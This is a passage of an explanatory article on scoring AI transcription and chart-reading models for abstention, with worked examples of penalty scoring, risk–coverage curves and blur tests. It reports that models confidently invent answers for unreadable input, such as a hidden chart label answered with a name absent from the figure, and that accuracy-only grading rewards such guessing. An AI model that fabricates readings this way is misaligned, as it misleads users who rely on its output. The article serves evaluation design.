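The safeguard removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, yet it lowered the accuracy of every model. A developer who looks only at accuracy would therefore reject the safeguard. On accuracy, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 12 points below GPT-5 and Grok 4, although it gave far fewer wrong answers than either. Deducting a point for each wrong answer puts it ahead of both. Kalai and colleagues used default settings and caution that this was not a controlled comparison of the models.

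All four models scored higher when the questions stated the penalty of 1 than when the researchers applied it without announcing it, and the safeguard raised their scores further. GPT-5, for instance, went from 0.05 to 0.18 with the penalty stated, and to 0.30 with the safeguard as well. But the safeguard also raised every score when the penalty was unannounced, so the experiment supports penalties more strongly than it supports stating them. The article also reports small gains with no penalty, but those didn't come from abstaining, because the researchers had replaced the safeguard with a prompt to choose the better of two answers.

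Without the safeguard, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so a model that always answered "I don't know" would have beaten them. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but still far too rarely, and the appropriate penalty for a wrong dose is much higher, at 999.

The experiment shows which scoring rules would favour a safer method, but not whether developers would train different models under those rules or how much of today's guessing comes from how tests are graded. Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they use a model, so a test with unstated penalties is closer to ordinary use. This objection is weaker for transcription, where an organisation can write one prompt for thousands of forms and state the penalty for an error in each field.

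### Common measures on ten doses

Researchers use several other measures of abstention, which can be compared on a small invented dataset. Suppose a model reads ten doses and gives each a confidence score. The table lists the doses from highest to lowest confidence. The last two columns show the result of releasing each dose together with all those above it.

| Confidence | Reading | Coverage | Selective risk |
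|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | right | 10% | 0% |
| 98% | right | 20% | 0% |
| 97% | right | 30% | 0% |
| 95% | wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 90% | right | 50% | 20% |
| 85% | right | 60% | 17% |
| 70% | right | 70% | 14% |
| 60% | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 55% | right | 90% | 22% |
| 40% | wrong | 100% | 30% |

A graph of the last two columns is a risk–coverage curve. It shows every threshold at once, so an organisation can find the highest coverage at a risk it can accept. Here, an organisation that accepts no errors can release only three doses, because the model was 95% confident in a wrong reading. The curve then falls only because the next three readings happen to be right.

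The measures from the studies of probes and tags describe results at one threshold. Abstention accuracy is the share of decisions to release or withhold a reading that are correct. Effective reliability is the average score when a right reading gets 1 point, a wrong one gets −1 and an abstention gets 0. For flag precision and recall, each withheld reading counts as flagged.

| Threshold | Abstention accuracy | Flag precision | Flag recall | Effective reliability | Total points if an error costs 999 |
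|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 0.7 | – | 0% | 0.4 | −2,990 |
| 65% | 0.8 | 67% | 67% | 0.5 | −993 |
| 96% | 0.6 | 43% | 100% | 0.3 | 3 |
| Withhold everything | 0.3 | 30% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Effective reliability is highest at a threshold of 65%, but at that threshold the system releases a wrong dose. When the penalty for an error is set at a level suited to doses, the 65% threshold scores far worse than withholding everything, and the 96% threshold scores best of the four.

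Effective reliability gives one point for a right reading, takes one away for a wrong reading, and gives zero for abstaining. A model with confidence *p* therefore expects *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points from answering, which is positive whenever *p* is above 50%. For a dose that needs 99.9% confidence, the measure would reward a model for releasing readings that are wrong almost half the time. The "net score" in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses the same points. Kalai and colleagues consider a 50% threshold unsuitable for some uses but arguably better than the 0% threshold of ordinary accuracy.

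Abstention accuracy has the same threshold, since releasing a reading is the correct decision with probability *p* and withholding it is correct with probability 1 − *p*. It can also mislead when used to compare models. A model that misreads every dose and withholds every reading has a perfect abstention accuracy of 1 and an effective reliability of 0, though it has transcribed nothing.

Partial credit can make effective reliability even more lenient. In their study of probes, Yao and colleagues gave a released answer 2*y* − 1 points, where *y* is the answer's correctness from 0 to 1 under each benchmark's own scoring script. If a script measured the share of matching characters, "take 60 mg" would have a *y* of 0.9 and earn 0.8 points despite the wrong dose, while an abstention would earn none. Fields such as doses and account numbers therefore need all-or-nothing grading.

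Flag precision and recall depend on which errors the model makes, so comparing models on them also requires each model's overall error rate. The tagging experiments showed that a model can improve its F1 score by adding errors and flagging them.

### Reporting errors, gaps and omissions separately

If a scoring program treats an empty field as an abstention, a silent omission gets the same score as a marked gap. The measures above also count all errors equally, a limit that Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in their proposal. Gardella and colleagues suggest marking names, dates, identifiers and other key facts in the reference text and scoring each kind separately. A scoring program could also count wrong, flagged and silently missing text separately within each kind.

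Suppose two systems transcribe 1,000 prescriptions that each list a dose and an allergy. As before, a wrong dose costs $500 and a marked gap costs $0.50. A dose left out with no mark costs $5, because the pharmacist notices and phones the prescriber. An allergy left out with no mark costs $500, the same as a wrong one, because nobody notices. All the numbers are invented.

| Field and system | Right | Wrong | Marked gap | Silently missing | Cost |
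|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose, system A | 970 | 30 | 0 | 0 | $15,000 |
| Dose, system B | 930 | 5 | 60 | 5 | $2,555 |
| Allergy, system A | 990 | 2 | 0 | 8 | $5,000 |
| Allergy, system B | 980 | 2 | 16 | 2 | $2,008 |

System A reads more of both fields correctly, but its errors carry more than four times the penalty. Wrong readings account for most of the difference in the doses, and silent omissions for most of the difference in the allergies. A single accuracy figure would hide both. A benchmark should publish the counts as well as the total penalty, so that an archive or a bank can apply its own penalties.

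A system that shows doubtful readings with a flag needs two more columns, one for flagged readings that are right and one for those that are wrong. Invented text also needs its own count, because a program that goes through the reference field by field will miss anything with no matching entry there, such as an extra surname in a list of prisoners.

The scoring program also needs a rule for how much missing text one mark can cover. If a model skips a paragraph and writes a single "[illegible]", a lenient rule might count the whole paragraph as marked. A stricter rule would require the model to state the extent of the gap, as TEI allows, and count any missing text beyond that as unmarked.

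### What counts as right when the text is damaged

Each of these scores requires a reference answer for every word. For damaged text, that answer can be what the writer originally wrote, what a person can read in the image, or what this particular model can get right.

Suppose a page has 100 damaged words, of which a person can read 60. Three models transcribe it:

- The guesser never marks a gap. It gets all 60 readable words right and guesses 20 of the other 40 correctly.
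- The careful reader marks the 40 words that a person can't read. It gets 55 of the other 60 right and misreads five. If forced to guess, it would have got 20 of the marked words right.
- The weak reader gets 20 of the readable words right and marks the other 80, all of which it would have got wrong.

The table gives the number of words each model handles correctly under each standard.

| Model | Original text | What a person can read | What this model gets right |
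|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| Careful reader | 55 | 95 | 75 |
| Weak reader | 20 | 60 | 100 |

A different transcriber scores highest under each standard. If the reference is the original text, a transcriber that guesses scores higher than one that leaves gaps, because a lucky guess counts the same as a reading and a gap earns no credit. This standard is popular because it is easy to apply. Researchers can take a clean page, damage the image and keep the original text as the answer, as in Blur-OCR. In a real archive, however, the original wording is often unknown.

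If the reference is what a person can read, the guesser's 20 lucky guesses count as fabrications. This standard is the closest to how editors work, and KIE-HVQA uses a version of it. But a specialist in old handwriting may read a line that a student can't, and either may complete a word from its context. The annotators also need to see the same image as the model, because an archivist holding the original paper can often read more than a black-and-white scan shows. With several annotators, the benchmark could treat a word as readable only if most of them agree on it.

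A model might also detect faint traces that people miss, in which case the human standard would wrongly count its reading as a fabrication. Researchers could test for this by changing the original word, applying the same damage and seeing whether the model's reading changes.

The last standard measures how well a model's abstentions match the words it would have misread. The tags in Blur-OCR follow this standard. The weak reader gets a perfect score under it while transcribing only a fifth of the words, so evaluators must separately measure how much the model reads. They also need a different answer key for each model, and they have to find out what the model would have written in each gap.

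For a permanent record, the human standard is the best of the three, because later readers need to know which words are visible on the page. The transcript can still include words the model restores from context, marked as supplied. A benchmark can support all three standards if it records the original word, where known, and whether people could read it, and requires each model to give its best guess for every gap. The question doesn't arise for FaithC4 because all of its text is legible.

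### Tests with missing or blurred input

The most direct test of abstention is to remove the evidence and count how often the model answers anyway. For the GPT-5 system card in 2025, OpenAI removed the images from questions about scientific charts and recorded how often a model still answered confidently. The older model o3 did so about 87% of the time and GPT-5 about 9%. Both models are now outdated, and an entirely missing image is easy to detect. A transcription model more often has to read a page on which one word is unreadable and the rest is clear.

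*How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, from August 2026, includes a blur test based on 250 charts from research papers. The researchers blurred one label at a time, then asked a question that depended on it, such as which label appears second in the legend. The label could be recovered from the rest of the figure in 215 of the blurred images and could not be in the other 228.

The table includes five of the eight models. The columns on admitted uncertainty cover the unrecoverable labels, and the last column shows how often a model was right when it gave an answer for a recoverable label.

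| Model | Quality of descriptions of clear charts (0–100) | Admitted uncertainty when asked directly | Admitted uncertainty in a description | Right on recoverable labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6 | 8% | 23% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.2 | 71% | 59% | 66% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 80.8 | 15% | 13% | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.9 | 7% | 3% | 22% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 62.2 | 5% | 2% | 15% |

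GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro described clear charts almost equally well, so an ordinary benchmark would barely distinguish them. When asked about an unrecoverable label, GPT-5.2 gave a specific answer 96% of the time. In one chart, the hidden label was "Academic Funding" and the model answered "Customer Support", which appeared nowhere in the figure. Gemini 3.1 Pro expressed uncertainty in 71% of cases, and none of the other seven models exceeded 19%.

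Across the models, answers about unrecoverable labels were right only 5% to 14% of the time. Right-or-wrong grading would give a model that guessed those few points and give nothing to a model that abstained because it couldn't read the label.

The wording of the prompt may explain part of the result. The questions about blurred labels included no hint that anything was wrong with the image. In another part of the study, the prompt included an instruction to say clearly when a question concerned something absent from the figure. On questions that could not be answered from the chart, GPT-5.2 scored 0.92 out of 1 and Gemma 3 27B scored 0.93, although Gemma had expressed uncertainty about only 8% of the blurred labels. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the unanswerable questions were about things like statistical significance, which a model can recognise as missing without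 inspecting a damaged label. Repeating the blur test with the same instruction would show how much the prompt matters.

GPT-4o graded the answers. In a separate check on descriptions of charts, it caught only 2 of the 30 cases of invented content that people had found. Grading a blurred label is easier because the researchers tell the grader which label they hid, but people should still check a sample of its decisions. The researchers ran each test only once, between March and May 2026, and the results may not hold for newer models from the same companies.

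The study tests models on questions about charts, so its percentages are not error rates for transcription. It also rewards a model for inferring a recoverable label without marking it as inferred, whereas a faithful transcription would have to mark that label as supplied.

A transcription version could use the same prescription in four states: intact, with the dose blurred but repeated elsewhere on the form, with the dose blurred and not repeated, and with the whole page blank. Each time, the researchers would tell the model to copy the page and mark anything it can't read. They would then count invented doses, marked gaps and silent omissions in each state. Without the intact form, a model that marks every dose as illegible would get a perfect score.
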